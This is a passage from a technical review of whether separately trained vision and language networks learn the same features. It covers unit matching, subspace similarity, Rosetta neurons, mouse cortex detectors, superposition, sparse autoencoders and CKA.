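Here $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the activations of the two units, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all photographs and positions. For the first layer, this gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations.

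Given the correlations between the units of two networks, the units can be matched with or without replacement. Matching with replacement pairs each unit in the first network with the most correlated unit in the second, so several units may share a partner. Matching without replacement gives every unit its own partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. Suppose unit 1 has correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 with units A and B, and unit 2 has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. With replacement, both units are paired with A. Without replacement, the best total is 1.1, which pairs unit 2 with A and unit 1 with B, even though unit 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with A and only 0.3 with B.

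Both methods gave most units the same partner, especially the well-matched units. Where the partners differed, the pairing without replacement was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when two networks use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit.

Even with replacement, the correlations in the first layer ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3. The table shows how many units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

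| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Lowest error in predicting a unit from the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.44 |

Over all five layers, roughly 900 of the 1,376 units had no match. Li and colleagues also describe the fifth layer as one of the two best matched, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages. The threshold is lenient, because two units with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variation. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, but this doesn't seem to explain the missing matches, because the results were qualitatively the same when Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also detects other kinds of dependence.

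These results are consistent with the curve detector findings. In each of the first three layers, the best-matched units were near-perfect counterparts, so a few kinds of unit could recur in every network even though most units do not. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that two units detect the same thing, as with the fur unit and the dog unit.

The 17% of first-layer units with no match are more surprising, since nearly everyone agrees that first layers learn edge filters. One likely reason is that two networks can have the same kind of filter at different settings. Two Gabor filters with the same orientation and stripe width but phases 90 degrees apart have almost uncorrelated outputs on photographs. A filter with a phase halfway between them would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each, as in the rotated two-unit example.

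### Predicting a unit from several others

A Gabor filter of any phase is a weighted sum of two filters whose phases are 90 degrees apart, because

$$\cos(a+\psi) = \cos\psi\,\cos a - \sin\psi\,\sin a.$$

A unit's signal could therefore be spread across several units in the other network, with no single unit matching it. If a unit is an equal mixture of five uncorrelated units in the other network, its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. It would count as unmatched in the table, although the other network contains all of its information.

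To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. They penalized the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each prediction would use as few units as possible. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction, and in the second layer, an average of 2.5 did almost as well as all 256. They concluded that small groups of units in the two networks span the same subspaces, but that the individual units within those subspaces differ. In the first layer, for example, they found groups of four units in each network that spanned the same four dimensions.

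The evidence that the same units appear in separately trained networks is much stronger in the first layer than in later ones. With the heaviest penalty, which leaves almost no weights, the error in predicting one network's units from another's is about 0.5 in every layer, so an error near 0.5 means the prediction is nearly worthless. Relative to that baseline, the best predictions captured about two thirds of the variation in the first layer, a third in the second and less than a sixth in the fifth. In the second layer, predicting from only a few units raises the error only slightly, partly because predicting from all of them doesn't work very well either.

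Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the predictions were so poor in layers 3 to 5. The fitting may be part of the reason. Adding a small penalty lowered the error in every layer, which suggests that the fits without one had either not finished or overfit the data. The deeper layers of the separately trained networks might therefore have more in common than the poor predictions suggest.

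### Matches between groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) defined a shared subspace exactly in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* and got a more negative result. They write a unit's activations over a set of images as a single vector $\mathbf{z}$. The span of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their vectors. Two groups with the same span can supply the next layer with the same signals.

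A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

$$\text{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \text{span}(Y)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_x| \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X,$$

and the same holds for every unit in $Y$ with respect to $X$. The distance is the length of whatever remains of $\mathbf{z}_x$ after subtracting the best weighted sum of the other group's vectors. A tolerance of 0 demands a perfect reconstruction, and a tolerance of 0.5 allows an error half as long as the vector itself.

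To find the largest match, Wang and colleagues start with every unit in both layers and delete any unit that can't be reconstructed, within the tolerance, from the other layer's remaining units. Each deletion leaves fewer units to reconstruct from, so more units may fail the test, and they repeat the procedure until every remaining unit passes. The similarity of the two layers is the share of their units that remain.

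Wang and colleagues trained several versions of VGG and ResNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 on ImageNet, with five networks for each comparison. The similarity between networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, which they attribute to early filters having few weights and so less room to differ. It was sometimes also higher near the output, which they attribute to accurate networks having to give nearly the same answers.

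They also looked for the smallest matching groups, meaning matches that aren't just unions of smaller ones. In the example of red cubes and blue eggs, the two layers would form one such match, with two units from each layer. If networks shared individual units, there would be many one-to-one matches. They found very few small matches of any kind, even close to the input.

These results depend heavily on the tolerance $\epsilon$. The similarity never falls as $\epsilon$ grows. At a tolerance of 0 it is practically zero for any two real networks, because they never agree perfectly. At 1 every unit would match, because setting all the weights in the weighted sum to zero leaves an error as long as the vector itself. If the best reconstruction of every unit misses 20% of the vector's squared length, the error is about 0.45 times the vector's length, so the similarity jumps from 0 at a tolerance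 of 0.4 to 1 at a tolerance of 0.5.

Strict tolerances exclude even very similar units. If two units have mean activations of zero and a correlation of 0.95, predicting one from the other leaves an error of 0.31, so they fail at a tolerance of 0.3. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between Wang and colleagues' low scores and the near-perfect pairs that Li and colleagues found in early layers. Wang and colleagues tried various tolerances, and their scores are good evidence that convolutional layers don't closely reproduce each other, though the layers may still have something in common.

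Two untrained networks were somewhat similar by this measure, which Wang and colleagues attributed to their random weights being drawn from the same distribution. A positive score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect shared learning.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different things or whether their own measure was poor. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, blames the measure, and gives an example in which the match is 0 although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces. But this is a very weak kind of sameness, because any two vector spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, even if one distinguishes dog breeds and the other distinguishes makes of car. The measure's all-or-nothing tolerance seems a better reason to doubt it, though that objection doesn't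 apply to measures that grade the similarity of whole layers.

### Units shared by different kinds of network

Both of these studies compared networks of the same design one layer at a time, so they would have missed a match between a unit in the third layer of one network and a unit in the fourth layer of another. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared units from all layers of eight very different vision models. Three were ResNet-50 networks, one trained with class labels, one with captions and one without labels. Two were transformers trained without labels, and three were generators, which turn random numbers into pictures.

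1. A generator produced 1,600 pictures, typically of one kind of thing, such as a breed of dog, and the researchers recorded its activations as it did so.
2. They ran the pictures through each of the other networks.
3. They resized the activation maps to a common size and correlated every unit in the generator with every unit in each other network.
4. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches.
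5. They kept the generator units that had a partner in every network, and merged those that seemed to be duplicates.

This usually left about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, they included the fish, the person's head and the shirt, along with contours, shading and skin tone. The method doesn't start from a list of concepts, so it can find units that network dissection cannot label.

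Editing experiments provide some evidence beyond correlation. When the researchers searched for generator inputs that lowered the activation of one shared unit, the beer disappeared from a picture of a glass. Lowering another unit's activation reduced the water in a fountain.

The generator and the classifier have such units in common even though their training tasks are very different. But 50 concepts is a small number for networks with many thousands of units. The test is also relative, so a unit's closest match may still be a poor one. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, supposed tongue units in both the generator and one of the ResNets fired where the tongue would normally be. Two networks can therefore share a unit that responds to the usual surroundings of a tongue rather than to the tongue. Most of the networks were also trained on ImageNet, so shared data may account for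 some of the agreement.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted how many such units are shared by networks of different sizes. They used a stricter rule, under which two units match only if each is the other's closest counterpart. The clearest comparison is between paired Pythia language models that differ only in random seed. The smallest pair had 517 matches among 3,072 units (17%), and the largest had 5,178 among 98,304 (5%). Untrained versions of the same models had only 51 and 106 matches.

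The vision models followed the same trend. The number of matches grew in proportion to $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of units and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, increasing the number of units from 40,000 to 600,000 gives about five times as many matches, but the fraction of units that match falls to about a third of its original value. When the researchers shuffled one network's activations so that the two networks' inputs no longer corresponded, the number of matches fell to between roughly 20 and 100 at every size.

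Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. A unit that mostly carries one feature can recur, while a unit that mixes many features does so differently in each network. In their model, the $r$-th most useful feature has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and a network has a budget proportional to $N$ for giving features clean units of their own. The best use of the budget is to isolate feature $r$ to the degree

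$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to a cutoff $r_0$, and to leave all less useful features mixed. For the total to equal the budget, $r_0$ must grow as $N^{1/\beta}$, and the number of matchable units grows at the same rate. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

The model also predicts that as networks grow, shared units respond more selectively to a single feature, while other units respond to a greater mixture. To check this, Dravid and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. As network size increased, the proportion of units whose images did rose among shared units and fell among the others. This fits the expectation that polysemantic units like unit 55 have no counterpart elsewhere. All these networks were transformers,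 so it is not yet known whether larger convolutional networks also share a smaller proportion of their units.

### The test in mouse cortex

Olah and colleagues also suggested looking for universal features in brains. If researchers used an artificial network to predict a feature that nobody had seen in a brain, and biologists then found it there, they would consider this "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Brains don't learn from ImageNet, so shared training data couldn't explain the match. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that curve detectors can't serve as the prediction because researchers already knew of them in animal cortex. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

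Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used these networks to generate 20 images per neuron, as different from each other as possible, each predicted to produce at least 85% of the neuron's strongest response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded at 75% of the level for their best single image, fairly close to the prediction.

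For many neurons, the 20 images all had the same pattern in one part of the neuron's field of view and varying pieces of one texture in the other. Simple cells, by contrast, need a fixed pattern throughout. Ding and colleagues confirmed this two-part structure in the animals with images built the same way. These images drove the neurons at 86% of the level of the original 20, compared with 31% for images with texture throughout.

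In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the textured part had finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers then took photographs of birds, filled the bird and the background with different stripes, and used the models to predict which piece of these pictures each neuron would respond to most strongly. For 77.5% of the neurons, that piece contained a boundary between stripes of different widths, and in about half of these cases the stripes also differed in angle. For another 21.6%, it contained a boundary where only the angle changed. Simulated simple cells usually responded most strongly to a single set of stripes with no boundary.

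Ding and colleagues write that their mouse neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. Both respond more strongly when one side of an image has a fine pattern and the other a coarse one, but the neurons seem more selective about texture. Their response fell to 55% when the researchers replaced the fixed part of the image with random pieces of photographs, and to 74% when they swapped in another neuron's texture. The detectors in InceptionV1 respond to many different textures. There are also only fifteen of them, whereas most of the sampled mouse neurons had the frequency difference.

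The evidence about cause is incomplete. The mice saw the two-part images, but the striped birds were tested only on the models. These models are convolutional networks, which might exaggerate the resemblance to InceptionV1, although the two-part images did activate the neurons in the mice. The neurons' preferred pieces of bird photographs tended to have the bird's outline where the two parts meet, which suggests that the neurons help find objects. In InceptionV1, researchers could go further and trace the weights from the detectors to later units that find boundaries.

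The study was an open-ended search for image changes that don't affect a neuron's response, not a test of the 2020 prediction. The team probably knew of the prediction, though, since one of its members, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links to neuroscience with the OpenAI group. The mouse neurons resemble the high-low frequency detectors, but it is too early to call them the same feature. To compare them directly, researchers could generate 20 varied images for each of the fifteen units in InceptionV1 and check whether one part of the image stays fixed while the texture in another part can shift, as with the mouse neurons.

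## Features as directions rather than units

Comparing two networks unit by unit can miss a feature they share if one of them spreads it over several units. Olah and colleagues found such spreading in InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car signal is spread over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs.

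Olah and colleagues doubt that these units respond to both cars and dogs because the network never separated the two, since it already had a unit specific to cars and then mixed that unit's signal with others. A later layer can still tell cars from dogs by combining several units. For example, if a dog activates units 1 and 2 and a car activates units 2 and 3, unit 2 is ambiguous by itself, but the three units together distinguish the dog from the car.

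If a second network had a dedicated car unit at the same depth, both networks would have a car direction, but it would lie along a single unit only in the second.

### Three directions in a plane

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has units. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. Any further direction overlaps with these, so a feature stored along one direction also registers along others, which is known as interference. Elhage and colleagues studied when this is worthwhile. One of the arrangements they found in small trained networks is a triangle, in which three directions in a plane lie 120 degrees apart:

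$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If the three features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer outputs $h = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + x_3d_3$. This layer has no rectifier, so its activations can be negative. To recover a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction and applies a rectifier. The interference between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5.

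| Features present at strength 1 | Before the rectifier | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative and the rectifier removes it, so the layer recovers the feature perfectly. When two are present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out.

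Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of images, independently of the others. Two or more are then present in only about 3 images in 10,000, and the average squared error is 0.00015. If the layer instead gave two features a unit each and ignored the third, the error would be 1 whenever the third was present. The average would then be 0.01, more than 60 times as large. But if each feature is present in half of all images, the triangle does worse than ignoring the third feature, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

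Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a network without the rectifier, storing extra features never improved overall recovery.

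Cars and dogs' heads are absent from most positions in a photograph, so image networks seem well suited to superposition. However, a unit that responds to unrelated things doesn't prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such units formed even though the network had enough units for every feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are directions, researchers need some way to find them, since a layer has infinitely many. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard version. It has two parts. The encoder takes a vector of activations $x$ and calculates how strongly each of the $F$ directions in the list is present:

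$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU is the rectifier and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ in those amounts, plus a constant vector $c$, to reconstruct the activations:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

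The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total amount of all the directions used, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero for any given input. The penalty includes $\|d_i\|$, the length of each direction, because otherwise training could reduce it by making the $f_i$ tiny and the directions very long. A larger $\lambda$ makes the $f_i$ sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values of $f_i$.

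The method assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that only a few are present at a time. It returns a list of directions and the amount of each one in each input, but someone still has to work out what each direction responds to, using much the same tests as for a unit. The list also leaves part of the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active at a time, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation. In the largest list, about 65% of the directions never became active in a sample of ten million words or word pieces.

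An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's output perfectly without using the same directions as the network. Suppose that the first two features of the triangle are both present at strength 1. The layer's output is $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. An autoencoder with only the three original directions needs one unit of each of the first two, so its penalty is $2\lambda$. If it also had a direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87), it could reconstruct the output with that direction alone, for a penalty of $\lambda$. If dogs usually appeared on grass, an autoencoder could therefore lower its loss by adding a direction for "dog on grass", even if no later layer responded specifically to the combination.

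### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve units in InceptionV1 leave gaps between the orientations they cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, learning two to eight times as many directions as there were units. Gorton then measured how these directions responded to the same kind of computer-drawn curves that the OpenAI group had used. Some closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations that no unit covered, filling several of the gaps.

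The autoencoders also split up some units that respond to more than one thing. One unit in mixed3b detects boundaries but responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a detector for the boundaries of fur. Gorton's autoencoder also broke down a unit in an earlier layer, which the OpenAI group had tried and failed to categorise, into directions for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

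A third case shows how much the features found depend on the autoencoder's settings. Some units in mixed3b respond to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder decomposed one of them mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and a third for double curves. Gorton suspected that the double-curve direction was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened. This is encouraging if one already believes that the single curves are the real features. But the method provides no way to tell which penalty is right, and somebody who had run only the first autoencoder would have listed a double-curve feature.

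Gorton presents these as examples that probably reflect a wider trend, not as a systematic survey. They come from a single network, so they support the view that features can be directions but don't show whether those directions recur in other networks.

### What it would mean for directions to recur

If any direction counts as a feature, the recurrence claim is too easy to satisfy, just as it is if any function of the input counts. A more informative claim is that for most directions in a list learned from one network, a list learned from a separately trained network contains a direction that is active on the same images. Testing this requires comparing activations rather than the angles between directions, because the order of units is arbitrary.

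Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, explain why such a comparison might succeed where unit matching fails. Suppose two networks each represent the same six uncorrelated features with three units. One network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. If each unit weights its two features equally, its correlation with its best match in the other network is 0.5. By Li and colleagues' threshold, the networks would have no units in common, even though they represent the same features.

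Longon and colleagues checked this in pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network stored artificial features, chosen from a set of 64, in 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost every unit had a best match below 0.5, even when the comparison included only features that both networks represented. When the researchers compared directions from sparse autoencoders instead of units, the average match rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. With 32 units, nearly all the features were present in both networks, and the match approached 1. With 8 units the match fell, probably because the two networks had kept different features, which even a perfect method for finding directions couldn't have changed.

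They then trained image networks with the same architecture on ImageNet from different starting weights. Directions again matched better than units in the deep layers, where units usually match worst. This is the most direct evidence that directions recur across separately trained image networks. It supports the claim that directions recur more than units do, but not the stronger claim that most directions recur.

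Superposition may also help explain why Li and colleagues' weighted sums predicted deeper units so poorly. For example, one network might store three equally variable, uncorrelated features in the triangle above, while another gives the third feature its own unit and stores the other two in opposite directions. The best weighted sum of the first network's units captures only two thirds of the variation in the second network's unit for the third feature, because removing the interference takes a rectifier, which a weighted sum lacks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for how much this effect lowers the scores of linear regression and two other standard measures of similarity. A low score on any of them is therefore weaker evidence that two networks differ than it appears to be.

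### One list for several networks

One can learn a single list for several networks instead of learning two lists and matching them afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this with three image networks: DINOv2, which learned without labels; SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; and ViT, which learned from ImageNet labels. All three are transformers, so the results are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

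Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but the 6,144 entries in the list are common to all. At every training step, the procedure picks one network $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ for a batch of photographs, and uses the resulting amounts to reconstruct the activations of all three:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \left\| A^{(j)} - E^{(i)}\!\left(A^{(i)}\right) D^{(j)} \right\|.$$

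Here $E^{(i)}$ is the encoder of the chosen network and $D^{(j)}$ contains network $j$'s direction for each entry, so an entry is a set of three directions, one per network, that should be active together.

The autoencoder could reconstruct each network's activations partly from another's, so the networks share information. More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three networks, but this doesn't mean much by itself, because two directions can be active equally often on entirely different images. A better measure is how often an entry active in one network is also active at the same place in the other two. For the hundred or so entries that contributed most to the reconstructions, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. If an entry were active at 1% of positions in each network independently, it would happen once in 10,000 times. The shared entries included colours, curves,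 thin wiry objects, dogs' faces and the open jaws of animals.

Some entries belonged to a single network, including several active only in DINOv2 that responded to tilted scenes or to lines converging towards a vanishing point. Thasarathan and colleagues connect these to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of the same picture.

Joint training can't create a relationship between networks where none exists. If nothing in SigLIP's activations helped to predict DINOv2's, no choice of directions would reconstruct one from the other. But joint training does affect which directions enter the list. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that it selects for concepts that all the networks represent well, since these reduce the total error most. The proportion of shared entries is therefore weak evidence of what proportion of each network's features are shared.

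Joint training can also combine different directions into a single entry merely because they occur together, such as a direction for fur in one network and a direction for dogs' bodies in another. The entry could encode the fur direction and reconstruct the body direction, so it would look like a universal dog feature.

Researchers can look for such differences by generating, for each network separately, an image that maximises the same entry. Thasarathan and colleagues found that for an entry that responds to brown grass, some networks' images also contained birds. For simple patterns such as curves, DINOv2's images showed the patterns at a much larger scale than the other networks' images did. So an entry can stand for somewhat different things in different networks, even when it is active on many of the same photographs.

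As a further check, they trained a separate, ordinary sparse autoencoder on each network and looked for the universal directions among those it learned. They counted two directions as a match when the cosine of the angle between them was above 0.5. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In ViT, 38% of the universal directions had a match, compared with 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. Random directions had no matches. The overlap was greater for the 1,000 universal directions most often active in all three networks. They conclude that joint training may find concepts that separate training would not find. But this assumes that separate training would produce much the same directions every time.

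### Different lists from the same network

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often don't learn the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed within a pair. They then matched the two autoencoders' directions one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a direction as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine of at least 0.7.

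In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of about 32,000 directions were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in the much larger Llama 3 8B. The unmatched share fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine of them, about 35% of the directions in a Pythia list still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched directions were easy to interpret, so a direction can be interpretable and still not appear when someone repeats the analysis.

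The overlap was lower for longer lists and higher after longer training. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty above overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier researchers who used the penalty with shorter lists had found more than 90% of directions in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations but not a complete inventory of what the network uses.

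Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found similar instability in image networks. They matched two lists of directions using the best one-to-one pairing and measured the average cosine between partners, which was 0.54 for TopK autoencoders on DINOv2. They suggest, as a rough interpretation, that half the directions stay the same and the rest are new. The same average could also mean that every direction changes somewhat, although Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups in language models, one with close partners and one without.

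Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. In an ordinary autoencoder, a direction can point anywhere, even where no photograph produces any activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first grouped them into 32,000 clusters and averaged the cluster centres instead. They also allowed each direction to deviate slightly from the average. The table compares methods on DINOv2, including convex matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its directions from data.

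| Method | Average cosine between runs | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The archetypal version is about as stable as the older method and reconstructs about as well as TopK. But stable directions aren't necessarily correct. In the published code, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with nearly the same directions. This alone would make their results agree more.

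A test with known answers gives better evidence that the directions mean something. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, fed them to image networks, and checked whether each kind of object got its own entry in the list. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, TopK averaged 82% accuracy and the relaxed archetypal version averaged 96%. However, the lists had exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object, and nobody knows the right number for ordinary photographs.

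### Features that need more than one direction

Lists of features may be unstable partly because some features aren't single directions. Barez and colleagues review evidence against the view that all features are single directions, including features spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that rely on nonlinear transformations. They regard the view as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

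The orientation of a curve is a plausible candidate. It varies continuously around a circle, so there's no natural number of curve detectors. Suppose a network represented orientation as an angle in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets would span the same plane. Gorton's additional curve detectors could be separate features that weren't visible in the units, or finer divisions of a single feature.

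Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence of this kind in the language model GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer and calculated how often each direction learned by one autoencoder reappeared in the others, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The average was about 75%, but most directions reappeared in either almost all of the other autoencoders or almost none, and the group that reappeared in almost all was larger.

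The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time, and that subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by the stable directions. In an artificial dataset with known features, the autoencoders also recovered the right subspace without recovering the individual features. The unstable directions also mattered less, since removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable directions as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. The 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose report may therefore understate how much of the important content is reproducible, at least in language models.

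### Separating the tool from the network

If two autoencoders trained on the same network produce different features, the difference comes from the autoencoders, because the network hasn't changed. Differences between autoencoders trained on two separate networks could come from the networks, the autoencoders or both, so comparing networks requires a baseline from training several autoencoders on each network.

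Suppose two lists from network A share 60% of their directions, matched by the correlation of their activations. If a list from A and a list from B share 50%, most of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders, and the networks may be very similar. If they share only 10%, the networks probably differ. An even more informative test is to look in several lists from B for the directions that appear in nearly every list from A. If one of those directions never appeared in B's lists, unstable autoencoders would be an unlikely explanation.

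Autoencoders can also make networks look more similar than they are. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched directions between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a family of language models, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published. These autoencoders had all started from the same random weights, which probably contributed to the good matches. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a warning that autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights can still produce directions with plausible descriptions. A comparison should therefore include untrained networks, as some of the unit-matching studies did.

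Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 26% of their universal directions for DINOv2 had a match in a separately trained list. But Fel and colleagues found that two separately trained lists for DINOv2 can differ a good deal, so many of the other 74% might have appeared in a second or third separate list, without any joint training.

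## Features as dimensions of image similarity

Lists of directions are unstable partly because a layer's activations can be divided into directions in many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing which images each network represents as similar, instead of comparing units or directions. Two networks agree in this sense if both represent a spaniel as similar to a beagle and very different from a bus, even if their units differ. A "feature" is then either a layer's whole pattern of similarities, called its kernel, or one of the dimensions that make up that pattern, such as how much an image resembles food.

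### Linear CKA

The most common measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same table for a layer of another network. After subtracting its mean from every column, one computes

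$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. The same number comes out if one first calculates how similar each pair of images is within each layer, and then multiplies the two tables of similarities entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of image similarities. It is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

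The earlier example of red cubes and blue eggs shows how CKA differs from matching units. Network A's activations for the four objects are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and network B's are the same points rotated by 45 degrees. $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ both have 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has size $\sqrt{32}$. The four entries of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ are all 2.83 or −2.83, and their squares add up to 32. CKA is therefore $32/(\sqrt{32} \times \sqrt{32}) = 1$, although no unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in B.

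CKA also ignores the order of the units and the overall scale of a layer, but it is sensitive to some changes that a later layer could undo. If network A's colour unit were ten times as large, a weighted sum could still recover every unit of B, yet CKA would fall to 0.71, because differences in colour would now far outweigh differences in shape in A. CKA is 0.82 for the version with rectifiers, in which B has one unit for each kind of object. In that version, all four kinds of object are equally far apart in B, while in A a red cube is closer to a red egg than to a blue egg.

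Measures based on the span of a group of units, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would ignore the enlargement of the colour unit. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for counting it. First, training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Second, if a layer has at least as many units as there are test images, weighted sums of its units can usually produce any pattern over those images, so a measure that ignores stretching gives all such layers the same score. Many convolutional layers are this large when every position counts as a separate unit.

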